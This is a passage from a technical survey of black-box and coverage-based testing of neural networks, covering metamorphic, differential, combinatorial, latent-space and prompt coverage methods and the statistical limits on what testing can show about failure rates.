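For an image classifier, g usually leaves the output unchanged, because a mirrored shark is still a shark. Testers can check more with an object detector. Ahuja and colleagues point out that mirroring a picture moves the box around each object to a predictable place (in a picture W pixels wide, a box from column a to column b should run from W − b to W − a). Pasting a new object into an empty part of the picture should also raise the number of objects detected.

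*DeepTest* (2017) uses a relation for steering. If a tester adds rain or fog to a road photograph, darkens it, blurs it or shifts it slightly, the steering angle should barely change. "Barely" is the difficult part. There is usually no single correct angle, so a relation that demands identical angles gives false alarms, and a loose one misses real errors. *DeepTest* sets the tolerance by the model's ordinary error:

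$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2\le\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$$

Here θ̂ is the manually recorded angle for the original photograph, θ_t is the model's angle for the altered one, MSE is the model's mean squared error on the original photographs, and the tester chooses λ. One of the three models in the paper has an MSE of 0.06. If that figure uses the paper's scale, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, then λ = 1 allows an error of about 6 degrees and λ = 4 allows about 12.

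This relation still needs a label, θ̂, but one label can serve many altered copies. In one experiment, the *DeepTest* team made 70,000 images out of 1,000. *DeepRoad* doesn't need the label. According to *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019), the tester compares the model's two angles with each other and reports an inconsistency if they differ by more than a threshold. As a result, a model that steers 10 degrees too far left in both sunshine and fog passes the test.

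Metamorphic testing also fails when the relation is wrong. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a mirrored "turn left" sign is a "turn right" sign, so the test reports an error when the model correctly changes its answer. A 6 rotated by five degrees is still a 6, so the tester has to decide at what angle the relation stops holding. Even when the relation is right, the tester can't tell from a violation which of the two outputs is wrong, or whether both are. Whether the altered images look like anything a camera would record is a separate problem, which later experiments address.

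Ahuja and colleagues cite experiments in which some relations for image classifiers exposed 71% of implementation bugs on average, which they consider far too low for safety-critical use. An implementation bug is a mistake in the code, so the figure is weak evidence of how many wrong answers the relations would find in a correctly coded network that has learned badly. Some relations for finding implementation bugs also require retraining the model, for example after reordering the input channels, so they can't be used on a finished model.

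### Differential testing

In *differential testing*, or back-to-back testing, the tester gives the same input to several models built for the same task and flags the input if their outputs differ. This requires no rule about how inputs and outputs relate. Pei and colleagues judged outputs this way in *DeepXplore*, although they used gradients, a white-box tool, to find the inputs.

Comparing models finds fewer errors when the models err on the same inputs. Suppose two models choose between two answers, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of inputs and are both wrong on 1%, so the tester catches nearly all the inputs that at least one model gets wrong. If they err on exactly the same inputs, they never disagree and the tester finds nothing. Models trained on the same open dataset may share many errors, because they learn from the same mislabelled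 examples and their training data lacks the same cases.

A disagreement between models doesn't show which one is wrong, as Ahuja and colleagues note. With three or more models, the tester can take a majority vote, but this assumes the majority is usually right, and shared errors undermine that assumption too.

### Partitions and combinations

Neither remedy tells the tester which inputs to try. The classic approach is *equivalence partitioning*: divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, and test some from every group. For a classifier the obvious groups are the classes. Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, score each class i by

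$$EP_i=\frac{n_i\,c}{n}$$

where nᵢ is the number of tests in the class, c the number of classes and n the number of tests. (The printed formula has c in the denominator, which must be a slip, since the score would then just be nᵢ.) A class with 50 of the 1,000 tests in a ten-class suite scores 0.5, and the ideal is 1 for every class. Equal numbers help a tester find a weak class, although they can misstate accuracy in use. Another measure from the same paper asks how close the tests lie to the centre of their class, but it uses features from the model under test and so isn't black-box.

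Testing a few inputs per group makes sense if all the inputs in a group pass or fail together. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* that testers of ordinary software assume this about inputs that run the same code. They add that adversarial examples break the assumption for neural networks, which can give different answers for two nearly identical pictures.

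Classes are also a coarse description of an input. A tester of a driving system might care about four factors, each with three values:

- weather: clear, rain, fog
- light: day, dusk, night
- road: motorway, city, rural
- traffic: light, medium, heavy

There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. *Combinatorial testing* requires only that every combination of t values, for some small t, appears in at least one test. There are six pairs of factors with nine pairs of values each, so for t = 2 the tester has 54 pairs to cover. Nine tests are enough:

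| Test | Weather | Light | Road | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | day | motorway | light |
| 2 | clear | dusk | city | heavy |
| 3 | clear | night | rural | medium |
| 4 | rain | day | city | medium |
| 5 | rain | dusk | rural | light |
| 6 | rain | night | motorway | heavy |
| 7 | fog | day | rural | heavy |
| 8 | fog | dusk | motorway | medium |
| 9 | fog | night | city | light |

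The nine tests contain six pairs each, 54 in total, so no pair appears twice. No smaller suite could cover every pair, because weather and light alone have nine pairs. A table like this is called a *covering array*. The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) gives the example of ten variables with five values each, which have 9,765,625 combinations.

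The nine tests can miss a failure that needs three factors at once. Suppose the car fails only when it is raining at night in a city. Test 6 has rain at night, test 4 has rain in a city, and test 9 has a city at night, but no test combines all three, so the car passes. The nine tests include 36 of the 108 possible triples, so any particular triple has a one in three chance of being tested. Covering all the triples takes 27 tests.

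The same counting can measure an existing test suite. A team that has driven in every combination of road, light and traffic, but only in clear weather, has 27 different tests, which cover 36 of the 54 pairs, or 67%. The team can use the missing pairs to decide what to collect next, but this method can't identify a factor that nobody listed, such as dirt on the lens.

The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, even for pairs of conditions. In ordinary software, a fault that rain and darkness trigger together usually appears whenever both are present. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) says that faults in learned systems may not be reproducible, so testing each combination once may not be enough. If a model fails on 10% of photographs taken in rain at night, a tester needs 22 such photographs for a 90% chance of seeing at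 least one failure.

### Geometric diversity

These methods all require someone to name the factors and sort the inputs by them. Another approach measures how varied a test suite is without naming any factors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't use the internals, training data or outputs of the model under test, so that a tester can apply it to a large set of unlabelled images before running the model.

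Their main candidate is *geometric diversity*. A second network, VGG-16, which its developers trained on ImageNet, turns every picture into a list of numbers (its *features*). The tester rescales each feature to run from 0 to 1 and puts the lists into a matrix V, one row per picture. The score is

$$G(S)=\det(VV^{\top})$$

The entries of VVᵀ measure how similar each picture's features are to every other picture's, and the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the rows span. For two lists of length 1 at an angle α, it is easy to work out:

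$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&\cos\alpha\\ \cos\alpha&1\end{pmatrix}=1-\cos^2\alpha$$

The score is 1 if the lists are at right angles, 0.75 if they are at 60 degrees, and 0 if they are identical. In practice, Aghababaeyan and colleagues take the logarithm of the score, because the determinant of a large suite can be too large for a computer to store.

A single duplicate makes the determinant 0 however varied the rest of the suite is, so the tester has to delete duplicates first. The determinant is also 0 if the suite has more tests than features. For example, the lists (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are all different, but they score 0 because three lists in two dimensions enclose no volume. The score also depends on each list's length as a vector, so doubling every value in two lists at right angles can raise it from 1 to 16. Rescaling each feature doesn't make the lists equally long, so a picture that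 produces large values in VGG-16 can raise the score without being unusual.

The method is black-box only with respect to the model under test, since it uses activations from inside VGG-16. It measures how varied the inputs are using features that VGG-16 learned from ImageNet photographs. A tester who applies it to handwritten digits or X-rays assumes that those features are still useful for such images.

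Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tried *normalised compression distance*, which relies on the fact that similar files compress well together. For two inputs x and y, with C for the compressed size, it is

$$\frac{C(xy)-\min(C(x),C(y))}{\max(C(x),C(y))}$$

If two inputs each compress to 100 bytes alone, the compression distance between them is 0.05 when they compress to 105 bytes together and 0.95 when they compress to 195. A third measure uses the standard deviation. Geometric diversity was the best guide to faults in the experiments.

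A measure that ignores the model can't tell which inputs that model finds hard. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, therefore combine geometric diversity with the model's uncertainty, using the Gini score from *DeepGini*. With p₁ to p_m for the probabilities that the model gives to the m classes, the score is

$$\xi(x)=1-\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i^2$$

The Gini score, which measures uncertainty, is 0.5 when the model gives two classes 50% each and about 0.02 when it gives 99% to a single class. The tester sets how many pictures people will label, and a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates) looks for sets of that size with high average uncertainty and high diversity. Diversity matters because selecting for uncertainty alone might produce a hundred versions of the same ambiguous digit. The method needs the output probabilities,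 so it doesn't work on a service that returns only a label. It's also poor at finding confident mistakes, because an error that the model makes with 99% confidence has close to the lowest possible Gini score.

### Coverage in a latent space

Geometric diversity is a score with no maximum, and it doesn't identify what a test set is missing. To list what is missing without asking a person to specify the factors, researchers have tried to learn the factors from data.

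The usual tool is a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks. The *encoder* compresses a picture to a few numbers, and the *decoder* turns them back into a picture. Training the two together pushes the output to resemble the original and the compressed numbers to roughly follow a bell curve. The space of compressed descriptions is called the *latent space*. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) gives a hypothetical example in which one number encodes the thickness of handwritten digits, so increasing it gradually changes the strokes. It adds that nobody controls whether the learned factors are ones a person would recognise.

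Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, define *manifold combination coverage* on this space. Let q(x) be the d numbers that the encoder produces for input x. Each number's range is cut into k intervals containing equal shares of the training data, and ρ looks up which intervals q(x) falls in. A suite A then has coverage

$$\mu(A)=\frac{|\{\rho(q(x)):\ x\in A\}|}{k^d}$$

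In their example with MNIST digits, d = 2 and k = 10, so the space is a grid of 100 cells. They encoded 45 pictures, deliberately leaving out all 2s and 6s. The pictures fell in 34 cells, so coverage was 34%. When they ran the decoder on empty cells, some of the resulting pictures were 2s and 6s, and one was a 0 in a style that the suite lacked. A tester can't find missing kinds of pictures so directly from a list of uncovered neurons.

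Manifold coverage also stays the same when developers change the model, while neuron coverage can differ even between equally accurate models. Byun and colleagues compare a network whose neurons use the sigmoid function, which is always above 0, with one that uses tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. At threshold 0, a single input gives the sigmoid network nearly 100% neuron coverage and the tanh network much less. The autoencoders used to compute manifold coverage can be much larger than the models under test. Theirs had 13 to 38 million parameters, while the models had between 44,000 and 967,000. The method saves computation by encoding each input only once for all the versions of a model that a team may train.

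The number of grid cells grows exponentially with d. In their main experiments, Byun and colleagues used seven dimensions with five or six intervals each, which makes 78,125 or 279,936 cells. They capped suites at 10,000 tests in most of these experiments, so a capped suite could cover at most 12.8% of the smaller grid or 3.6% of the larger.

Dola and colleagues consider full combination coverage intractable. On several of their datasets it would mean about 10⁸¹ combinations. They also object that some latent dimensions carry no information, that some combinations never occur, and that an encoder will assign a cell to any input, including a picture of static. Their *input distribution coverage* deals with each objection in turn:

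1. Discard inputs that a separate detector judges to be unlike the training data.
2. Encode the rest, and discard those whose codes lie unusually near to or far from the centre of the latent space.
3. Drop the dimensions that carry no information.
4. Cut the remaining dimensions into intervals.
5. Count the combinations of t values that the suite covers, as in the driving example, and divide by the number that can occur.

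Their example uses dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes in 4,096-pixel images. An autoencoder with six latent dimensions learned horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and left the sixth dimension unused. If each dimension is divided into three intervals, the five used dimensions give 90 pairs of intervals from two different dimensions. Including the sixth would raise the total to 135, but the 45 extra pairs would correspond to no visible difference.

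Step 2 relies on almost all points in a many-dimensional bell curve lying at a similar distance from the centre. With 20 dimensions, 99% of points have a squared distance between 7.4 and 40. If all 20 values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the squared distance is at most 5. Hardly any input will have that combination, so a test suite should not lose credit for lacking it. The tester chooses how much of the distribution to include. Dola and colleagues suggest 95% for a non-critical system and 99.999% for a critical one.

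*TEASMA* (2023) presents the filter in step 1 as an advantage over white-box measures, which count every input whether or not it resembles the training data. The filter stops a tester from raising coverage with random noise, but it judges whether an input is valid by its resemblance to the training data. If the training set has no pictures of fog, nothing in training would lead the autoencoder to learn a dimension for fog, the detector may reject the tester's foggy pictures, and the suite can reach full coverage without them. By contrast, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* recommends some testing outside the training distribution where test conditions and actual use may differ.

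A tester can also choose a combination of latent values and decode it into a new test. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) does this to produce rare inputs. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that rare inputs don't necessarily make a model fail. It also criticises black-box methods that repeatedly alter a picture until the model errs, because they need so many queries. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses an autoencoder whose latent values are discrete codes rather than continuous numbers. All of these methods produce synthetic pictures, which may not be valid inputs.

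### Prompt coverage

Language models have brought back the written task description, which image classifiers lack. When a developer asks a model to write a program, the prompt lists the requirements, and a tester can check how many of them the tests address. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this for tests of the generated program, not of the language model itself.

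One of their examples is a prompt for a function that averages the integers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. Suppose the model's code omits the check for n greater than m. A test with n = 1 and m = 5 runs every line of the program and passes. Only a test where n is greater than m, such as n = 7 and m = 5, exposes the mistake.

Prompt coverage relies on a language model's *surprise* at a text, which is high when the model considers the text improbable. For a test T made up of tokens t₁ to t_n, and a set of requirements R, it is

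$$H(T\mid R)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},R)$$

The tester computes this once with the prompt as it stands, and again after making the model pay more attention to one requirement Rᵢ (written Rᵢ⁺). The test covers Rᵢ if the emphasis lowers the surprise by enough:

$$H(T\mid \dots R_i^{+}\dots)-H(T\mid R)<\tau,\qquad \tau\le 0$$

The prompt coverage of a suite is the share of requirements that at least one test covers. The idea is that focusing more on the requirement "return −1 if n is greater than m" makes a test with n = 7 and m = 5 seem more natural but does not affect a test with n = 1 and m = 5.

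The surprise of a long test is unreliable, so in practice Tambon and colleagues ask the model whether the test follows from the requirements and use the probability of a single token that means yes. If emphasising a requirement raises that probability from 0.60 to 0.75, the surprise falls from 0.51 to 0.29, a change of −0.22. With τ = −0.1, the requirement would count as covered. They tuned τ on a small set of examples because changing the attention itself adds noise.

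Both H terms need output probabilities, and the emphasis needs access to the model's attention modules, so Tambon and colleagues had to exclude closed models. They used Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 3, whose weights are public. The method is black-box with respect to the program under test because it never uses that program's code, but it requires white-box access to the language model used for measurement.

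The study tested whether the measure helps by having another language model, GPT-4.1-nano, write more tests for faulty programs whose faults a small test suite had missed. The model received either the faulty program with the unexecuted lines marked or the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked. A new test *triggers* a fault if the faulty program and a correct one behave differently on it, and *detects* the fault if the correct program also passes and the faulty one fails.

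| Benchmark | Faulty programs | Guide | Triggered | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | code coverage | 54 (61.4%) | 16 (18.2%) |
| HumanEval+ | 88 | prompt coverage | 81 (92.0%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | code coverage | 35 (51.5%) | 16 (23.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | prompt coverage | 52 (76.5%) | 39 (57.4%) |

Tambon and colleagues summarise this as over 30% more faults, but the gains are 31 and 34 percentage points, so the prompt-guided tests detected roughly two and a half times as many faults.

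It's less clear that the coverage measure caused the improvement. On HumanEval+, the code-guided tests triggered 54 faults but detected only 16 of them, so in most cases the generator had found an input that exposed the fault but written down the wrong expected output. One would expect this from a generator that works from a faulty program, whereas the other generator worked from the requirements. A comparison with a third generator that sees the prompt without any marks would separate the effect of the coverage measure from the effect of working from requirements instead of code, but the experiment doesn't include one.

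Tambon and colleagues also found some separate evidence for the measure itself. They fitted a statistical model to suites of different sizes and found that, at the same number of tests, higher prompt coverage went with a higher chance of detecting a fault. For suites of three tests on HumanEval+, that chance was 39 percentage points higher at full coverage than at no coverage when coverage was measured with Qwen2.5-Coder, and 15 points higher with Gemma 3. On LiveCodeBench, where the requirements are often buried in a story, the gains were 7 and 9 points. The effect shrank as the suites grew.

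## What can be settled by argument alone

The three-neuron network is enough to show that full coverage does not guarantee a correct network, but only experiments can show whether test suites with higher coverage tend to find more faults.

### Full coverage with a fault still present

The network outputs "yes" when its two inputs differ by more than 0.5. Tests A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1) activate all three hidden neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%. If the specification requires "yes" whenever the inputs differ by more than 0.4, the three tests still pass, because their differences are 1, 1 and 0. But the network wrongly outputs "no" for every difference above 0.4 and up to 0.5, such as for the input (0.45, 0). If the two inputs are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, that is 11% of cases.

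No coverage score could have revealed this, because a tester computes coverage from only the network and the inputs. Changing the specification from 0.5 to 0.4 makes a correct network faulty without changing any of its activations. Sun, Huang and colleagues state in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, the published version of their work on sign-sign coverage, that their criteria ignore the expected outputs.

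A test set with higher coverage can even be worse at finding faults. The input (0.45, 0) covers only one of the three neurons but exposes the fault, while A, B and C together cover all three and expose no fault. The score also depends partly on h3, which has no effect on the output. Replacing C with D = (0.5, 0.5) lowers coverage to 2/3, although C and D both test that equal inputs get a "no".

So a low score doesn't prove that a test suite is poor, either. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) takes the low scores of a network called Tiny TaxiNet as a sign that its simulator-generated test set may not have exercised the network enough. That may well be true, but the scores would also be low if many of the uncovered neurons were like h3.

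A stricter criterion doesn't remove the problem. Sun and colleagues call one criterion weaker than another if every suite that fully satisfies the other also satisfies it. In their ordering, neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage, which is weaker than *safety coverage*. Safety coverage requires a test for every combination of signs that the hidden neurons can take. The small network has six combinations (a sum of zero counts as positive), and six tests cover them:

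| Test | Signs of h1, h2, h3 | Gap | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0) | + − − | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| (0, 0.9) | − + − | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| (1, 0.3) | + − + | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| (0.3, 1) | − + + | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| (0, 0) | + + − | 0 | no | no |
| (1, 1) | + + + | 0 | no | no |

All six pass, and the network is still wrong in 11% of cases. The failing input (0.45, 0) has the same signs as (0.9, 0), so under safety coverage it counts as already tested. Nobody could run the full set for a large network anyway. Lecture slides by Sun's co-author Xiaowei Huang give more than 2^10,000 as an example of the number of combinations.

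A suite that meets only the weaker criterion can do better. The tests (0.45, 0), B and C expose the fault with full neuron coverage, even though they fall well short of safety coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that nothing in theory guarantees that a stricter criterion detects more faults.

Dividing activations into finer sections can expose the fault, but doesn't guarantee it. With k-multisection coverage and k = 4, a suite can satisfy the criterion using gaps of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, all of which pass. With k = 10, full coverage would expose the fault because one section of h1 runs from 0.4 to 0.5, exactly where the fault lies. If the specified value were 0.48, however, a test with a gap of 0.45 would cover the same section and pass. Full coverage would prove correctness only if all the inputs that a criterion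 treats as equivalent passed or failed together, and nothing about activations ensures that.

A tester who had read the specification would have tried a gap just above 0.4 and found the fault with one test. Avionics engineers write tests from the requirements for this reason.

### How few images can cover every neuron

Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits to show how undemanding neuron coverage can be. According to Mani and colleagues, they picked 25 images at random from the MNIST test set and, wherever a neuron was not active, gave it a random value between 0 and 0.1. The altered images reached complete coverage. "Neuron" here probably means a pixel, since the input layer has one neuron per pixel. In that case the change amounted to faint grey noise on a black background. (Giving hidden neurons positive values would simply be switching them on by hand, which would show nothing.)

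*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports the same result as close to 100% neuron coverage rather than full coverage. It also reports a more extreme case, in which two test inputs reached 100% coverage on LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, because most inputs activate its neurons. According to the paper, testers can still find corner-case behaviour after neuron coverage reaches 100%.

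Neuron coverage isn't always this easy to satisfy. Pei and colleagues ran all 10,000 MNIST test images through three digit classifiers and reached only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage. Differences in the networks and the threshold probably explain much of the contrast. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* found a threshold of 0 the easiest to satisfy. The 25 images show that full coverage alone is very little evidence of thorough testing, since 25 digits are not an adequate test of a digit classifier. They don't show that neuron coverage is useless as a measure.

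The same group's main experiment is more informative because it includes networks with known errors. Sun and colleagues trained ten digit classifiers, each at least 97% accurate. A few of their generated tests achieved high neuron coverage, even when they chose only tests that were not adversarial examples. When they generated pairs of tests for sign-sign coverage on the same networks, between 5.8% and 18.9% of the pairs were adversarial. So a tester could have reported high neuron coverage and no errors on networks that make errors.

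Their own criterion doesn't certify correctness any better. Two of the ten networks reached 100% sign-sign coverage even though 9.4% and 12.0% of their pairs were adversarial. Sun and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and suggest calling a network robust if coverage is high and the share of adversarial examples is low. But then the share of adversarial examples, rather than the coverage, distinguishes a good network from a bad one.

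### What should happen to the score as tests are added

A score can also be hard to use for reasons that have nothing to do with faults. Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage criterion should be *monotone*, meaning that adding tests never lowers it. For test suites X and Y,

$$X\subseteq Y\ \Rightarrow\ f(X)\le f(Y)$$

A coverage criterion should be independent of the order of the tests and have a known maximum, so that a tester can tell when to stop. Any criterion that measures the covered share of a fixed list has both properties, but they are not enough to make it informative. For example, the share of the alphabet that appears in the tests' file names has both properties but is unrelated to how well the tests exercise the model.

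The target of this argument is NLC, which scores a layer by how widely its activations spread and vary together. (Two of the five authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier proposed surprise coverage, a competing criterion.) Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The average is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding tests with activations of +5 and −5 gives

$$\frac{10^2+(-10)^2+5^2+(-5)^2}{4}=62.5$$

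The larger suite contains everything in the smaller one, and its new tests might be interesting boundary cases, but its score is 37.5% lower.

Yuan and colleagues repair this by updating the score only when it rises, but the same four tests can then end with at least three different scores, depending on their order:

| Order of arrival | Tests that count | Final variance |
|---|---|---|
| +10, −10, +5, −5 | +10, −10 | 100 |
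| +10, −5, −10, +5 | +10, −5, −10 | 72.2 |
| +5, −5, +10, −10 | all four | 62.5 |

So the plain formula is independent of order but not monotone, the repaired version is the reverse, and neither has a maximum.

To measure how much image order affects NLC, Kim and colleagues computed it for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets on three networks each, shuffling the images 20 times. The lowest score was below the highest by 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and by 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. These are the largest differences between runs, and on CIFAR-10 the standard errors imply that a typical run was within about 1% of the average. A tester can get the same score every time by fixing the order, but a 5% difference in NLC between two ImageNet suites may still come from the order of the images.

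There are problems with the sum itself. These two covariance matrices describe different relations among three neurons:

$$\Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad \Sigma_2=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&0\\2&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The middle neuron varies with both of the others in Σ₁ and with neither in Σ₂. The entries of each matrix add up to 16, so NLC gives both layers 16/9. Adding up the layers' scores also loses information. In all of Kim and colleagues' experiments, the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total, so the score almost entirely measured that layer.

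Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with the determinant, which is 56 for Σ₁ and 48 for Σ₂. They accept that this wouldn't make the score monotone or give it a maximum. It would also cause a problem that geometric diversity has, because the determinant of the covariance matrix is 0 unless the suite has more tests than the layer has neurons. A layer of 4,000 neurons would score 0 until the suite had at least 4,001 tests. A single neuron with the same output on every test would also make the score 0.

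There is still a reasonable case for NLC, because thresholds discard information. Yuan and colleagues plotted the outputs of two neurons in a digit classifier and noted that images of the digit 1 alone would activate both, so a test suite could fully cover the pair without including the other nine digits. They also object that the older criteria wouldn't detect a quarter turn in the cloud of points for the digit 7, even though it would change how the neurons are related. This second objection partly applies to NLC too. For a suite made up only of 7s, a quarter turn swaps the two variances and reverses the sign of the covariance. NLC adds absolute values, so its score for the pair stays the same.

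An unbounded score can still guide a search for new tests, because the search program only has to compare one candidate's score with another's. Kim and colleagues agree that NLC is useful for this. But a developer deciding whether to stop testing can't tell from an NLC of 1.9 how much is left to do. Yuan and colleagues reply that developers should simply try to raise network coverage, which isn't comparable to coverage of a program.

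The two groups also disagree about how to judge a criterion. Yuan and colleagues assumed in advance how a good criterion should rank certain test sets, for example that it should score adversarial examples above the ordinary test set. Kim and colleagues object that this confuses coverage with the ability to find faults, since a suite of only adversarial examples may find many errors while leaving ordinary inputs untested. This objection seems right, and the input (0.45, 0) is a small example of it.

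Kim and colleagues' counterexample to another of the rankings is weaker. Yuan and colleagues assumed that the test set should score higher than 1,000 of its images that they had altered by adversarial methods without changing the network's answers. Kim and colleagues compared ordinary and altered images on 101 *mutants*, versions of a model with artificial faults. The altered images detected 46 mutants, only two more than the ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues also describe altering the test set itself rather than a sample of 1,000 images, which removes the tenfold difference in size that partly justified the original ranking.

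### Test accuracy and accuracy in use

Unlike coverage, test accuracy measures correctness directly and has a known margin of error. But it estimates accuracy in deployment only if test inputs come from the same population as deployment inputs. In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) make the same point about training, that a model's average error on its data approximates its true error only if the data follow the real-world distribution, a condition that often can't be met.

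Suppose a model is right on 98% of pictures taken by day and 68% of those taken at night. If 90% of the test pictures were taken by day, it scores 95% on the test. But if half of the pictures it sees in use are taken at night, its accuracy in use is 83%. A larger test set from the same source would only measure the 95% more precisely.

If the testers recorded when each picture was taken, they can correct for this without collecting anything new. With a_c for the accuracy under condition c and q_c for that condition's share of use, the estimate is

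$$\text{accuracy in use}=\sum_c q_c\,a_c$$

This is called *reweighting*. It makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends heavily on cases that were rare in the test set. With 900 daytime pictures and 100 taken at night, the margin of error is about 1.2 points for the 95% figure and about 4.6 points for the reweighted 83%. A test set with 500 of each would reduce the second margin to 2.1 points.

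Reweighting is also valid only if "night" covers the same conditions in the test set and in deployment. If the test pictures show lit motorways and the users drive on unlit lanes, the 68% is the wrong number for the sum.

It fails completely for a condition that the test set lacks. Suppose 5% of the pictures in use are taken in fog, none of the test pictures are, and the model's accuracy on everything else in use is 83%. Its accuracy in fog could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall accuracy could be anything from

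$$0.95\times 83\%+0.05\times 0\%=78.85\%\quad\text{to}\quad 0.95\times 83\%+0.05\times 100\%=83.85\%$$

More tests without fog cannot narrow this five-point range. Reweighting cannot narrow it either, because it multiplies each test result by the condition's share in use divided by its share in the test set, which for fog is 5% divided by zero. If a model fails on only 0.1% of other inputs, fog could account for almost all its failures. This calculation is possible only because someone thought of fog and knew how common it was.

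Mani and colleagues say that test accuracy can be trusted if the test set covers the data well, with equal numbers in each class and plenty of borderline cases. They also say that accuracy holds only if deployment inputs resemble the test set. These claims conflict, because a set that deliberately includes many hard cases doesn't resemble deployment inputs. Testers can reweight the result, but only if they know how common each kind of case is in deployment.

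### How many tests a small failure rate requires

Suppose the test inputs do come from the right population, and the model passes every test. If its true failure rate is p, the probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

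If a model passes all n tests, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Passing 100 out of 100 tests is compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and passing all 10,000 tests in the MNIST test set is compatible with a rate of 0.03%. To show that a model fails at most once in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

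For small networks, random testing can compare well with coverage. In the three-neuron network, six tests achieved safety coverage but missed a fault that affects 11% of inputs. Drawing 26 tests at random from the same square would expose the fault with 95% probability. But if the value in the specification were 0.499 instead of 0.4, only 0.1% of inputs would fail, and reaching the same probability would take about 3,000 random tests.

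Reliability engineers did these calculations long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish the failure rates that life-critical systems need. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the rule above requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

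Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the limit in a way that is easier to remember. If a system has run for some time without failing, and its record is the only evidence, the chance that it will run for the same time again is about one half. The version for separate tests is short. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, then after n passes the probability of n more is

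$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{2n}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{n}\,dp}=\frac{n+1}{2n+1}\approx\frac12$$

The 3/n rule also requires independent tests, but the tests in many large sets are not independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces three million frames in 28 hours, but successive frames are nearly identical, so the drive contains far fewer than three million independent tests. Likewise, the 70,000 images that *DeepTest* generated from 1,000 originals amount to far fewer than 70,000 independent tests. Even independent tests can't reveal failures in conditions they leave out. If one input in 100,000 is foggy and the model fails on all the foggy ones, it fails ten times per million inputs, but three million passes in clear weather won't show this.

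The rule also fails when a team chooses a model by its test results. Suppose a team trains 100 models, each with a failure rate of 3%, and tests each on 100 inputs. Each model has a 4.8% chance of passing all its tests. If the models' failures are unrelated, there is a 99% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. The rule doesn't hold for that model, because the team chose it for a score it got by luck.

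Combining two models avoids the three million tests only if we know the models fail independently. Suppose each fails once in a thousand inputs, which takes about 3,000 passed tests to show, and the system fails only when both do. If their failures are independent, the system fails once in a million inputs. If the second model instead fails on 1% of the inputs where the first fails, the system fails once in 100,000 inputs, ten times as often. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption for separately written versions of a program and concluded that experiments can't justify it at such low failure rates. Checking directly that the two models fail together at most once in a million inputs again takes three million tests.

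## Experiments on whether coverage tracks faults

Researchers have looked for a link between coverage and faults by comparing test suites, comparing models, and using coverage to guide a search for errors. Their results depend heavily on which errors they count as faults and on whether the compared suites have the same number of tests.

### What the experiments count as a fault

The most direct way to count faults is to count natural misclassifications, which are ordinary test inputs that the model gets wrong. Accurate models make few such errors. A digit classifier that is right on 99% of the 10,000 MNIST test images makes 100 errors, so a random suite of 50 of those images contains 0.5 errors on average.

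Yuan and colleagues used two standard algorithms to generate adversarial examples for three image classifiers, and more than 98% of the attacks succeeded. At that rate, the number of faults in a test suite roughly equals the number of attacked images, regardless of the suite's quality.

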